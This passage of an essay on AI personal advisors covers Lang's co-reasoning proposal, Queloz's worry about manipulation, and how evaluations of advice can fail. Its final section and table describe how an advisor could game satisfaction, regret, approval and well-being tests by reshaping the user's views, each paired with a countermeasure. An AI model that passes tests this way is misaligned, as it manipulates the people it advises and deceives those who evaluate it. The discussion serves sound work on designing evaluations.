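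Villiger thinks a chatbot can help a person commit by prompting her to reflect or by mentioning a consideration that she then adopts as her own. Accepting the chatbot's verdict without recognising any reason in it would not count as commitment. He also suggests that an advisor look for signs of parity, such as options that serve different kinds of value, neither of which dominates, and choices that several explanations fit equally well. The advisor could then tell the woman that the decision may be hers to make and not something it can work out for her.

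Agnes Callard writes about people who want to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Someone who signs up for a music class may not love music yet, but may suspect that it is worth loving. Lang, who builds on Callard's account, explains that such a person acts on "proleptic" reasons, which make some sense to her now but which she will fully understand only if she acquires the value. Advice that fitted only her present tastes might be to skip the class.

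Later approval seems to be a better test for aspiration, since the music lover she becomes will be glad she went. But a successful recruiter for almost any cause could point to a grateful recruit. On Callard's account, teachers can help an aspirant acquire a value, but acquiring it is "not work someone can do for or to you". So it matters whether the woman was already aspiring to a bigger career before the chatbot praised it, and we can't learn that from her gratitude afterwards.

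### The present self or the aspiring one?

An advisor built to respect such aspirations faces the Anchoring Problem, which is whether to keep following its user's old values or switch to her new ones. Lang imagines an advisor that models both the person its user is and the person she wants to be, and gives whatever advice it expects to bring her closer to being that person.

Suppose the woman told it in March that she wanted to be more present for her family, and it advises her in June to turn down weekend work. She replies that this isn't who she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations:

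- The advisor misunderstood her in March.
- She has genuinely changed.
- She still holds the old value but finds it hard to live up to, and is making excuses.

If a person later says she "never" wanted what the advisor recommended, the advisor may have been wrong about her values, whereas if she says she "no longer" wants it, her values may have changed. Either statement could also be an excuse, which is harder to detect because it can sound exactly the same.

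Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user owe each other explanations. The advisor asks what changed and says why it is doubtful. It expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, large and unexplained change than for a small one. By default, the advisor supports the values the user has endorsed after thinking them over, though she can challenge them. If they can't establish what happened, the advisor leaves its models unchanged until it learns more.

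That last rule favors the user's old values. As Lang accepts, people can't always explain why they have changed, and a user who is bad at explaining herself might have to argue with an advisor that still relies on what she used to value. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant with an outdated picture of its user could hinder changes in her values in a similar way. An advisor that adapts to everything she says has the opposite fault, because it would also follow changes that it had caused.

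The philosopher Matthieu Queloz had argued that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang answers that co-reasoning leaves the decision with the agent. In a commentary on Lang's paper, Queloz warned that companies or governments could use such advisors to manipulate people. He also doubted that a person and a computer could reason together as equals. The advisor can always reply that the person felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and the person may find that hard to resist even when the advisor is wrong. Queloz worried, too, that personal advice would turn political problems into matters of self-improvement.

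Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a properly built advisor would take in information only from its user, which would leave outsiders no easy way to steer it. He accepts that it would be difficult to make companies comply and to check that they had. He thinks strong evidence, such as the 132 occasions, ought to be hard to resist. She would take it seriously if 30 friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the pattern in her own diary. He says the effect on politics would depend on the user's own aspirations, which may well be political.

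The comparison with friends is weaker than it looks because thirty friends have seen her in different settings and can disagree with one another, while the advisor's 132 records may all come from its own conversations with her. Lang himself warns that a user might accept a false description of herself and then grow into it. He suggests that advisors should exert little influence by default, for example by sticking to plainly stated facts. Rahman's chatbots were similarly cautious and no outsider steered them, but people's priorities still shifted.

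### Passing the test by changing the user

Villiger describes how a film recommender could improve its predictions without learning anything more about its users. People tend to grow fonder of things they see repeatedly. If the system keeps recommending thrillers to someone who only half likes them, and she keeps watching because searching for something else takes time, she may come to like thrillers. The predictions would then become accurate because her taste had changed to match them.

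An advisor could pass most forward-looking tests in a similar way, whether or not anybody designed it to.

| Test | How changing the user could be enough | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| She is satisfied with her decision | Praise whichever option she took | Ask whether people who got the opposite advice are equally satisfied |
| She has no regrets | Draw her attention away from the life she gave up | Have someone else ask her about both lives in detail |
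| The person she becomes approves | Encourage values that favour the recommended option | Record what she hoped to become before she gets any advice |
| Her well-being improves | Teach her to expect less, so that she rates the same life more highly | Measure sleep, health and friendships as well as her overall rating |

Satisfaction and approval are the easiest tests for an advisor to pass, because the advisor only has to affect how the person sees the decision. Regret requires her to compare her life with one she never lived. An advisor could influence that comparison by describing the other life as lonely or dull, and she would have no experience of it to check the description against.

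To pass a broad test of well-being, an advisor would usually have to make a real difference to a person's life. It might do so by changing what she wants, as Carroll and colleagues' AI personal trainer did. That can be welcome, but an advisor could also persuade her to give up an ambition that was making her anxious. She might then sleep better, see more of her friends and score higher on every questionnaire. The scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether she had outgrown the ambition or whether the advisor had talked her out of something she should have pursued.
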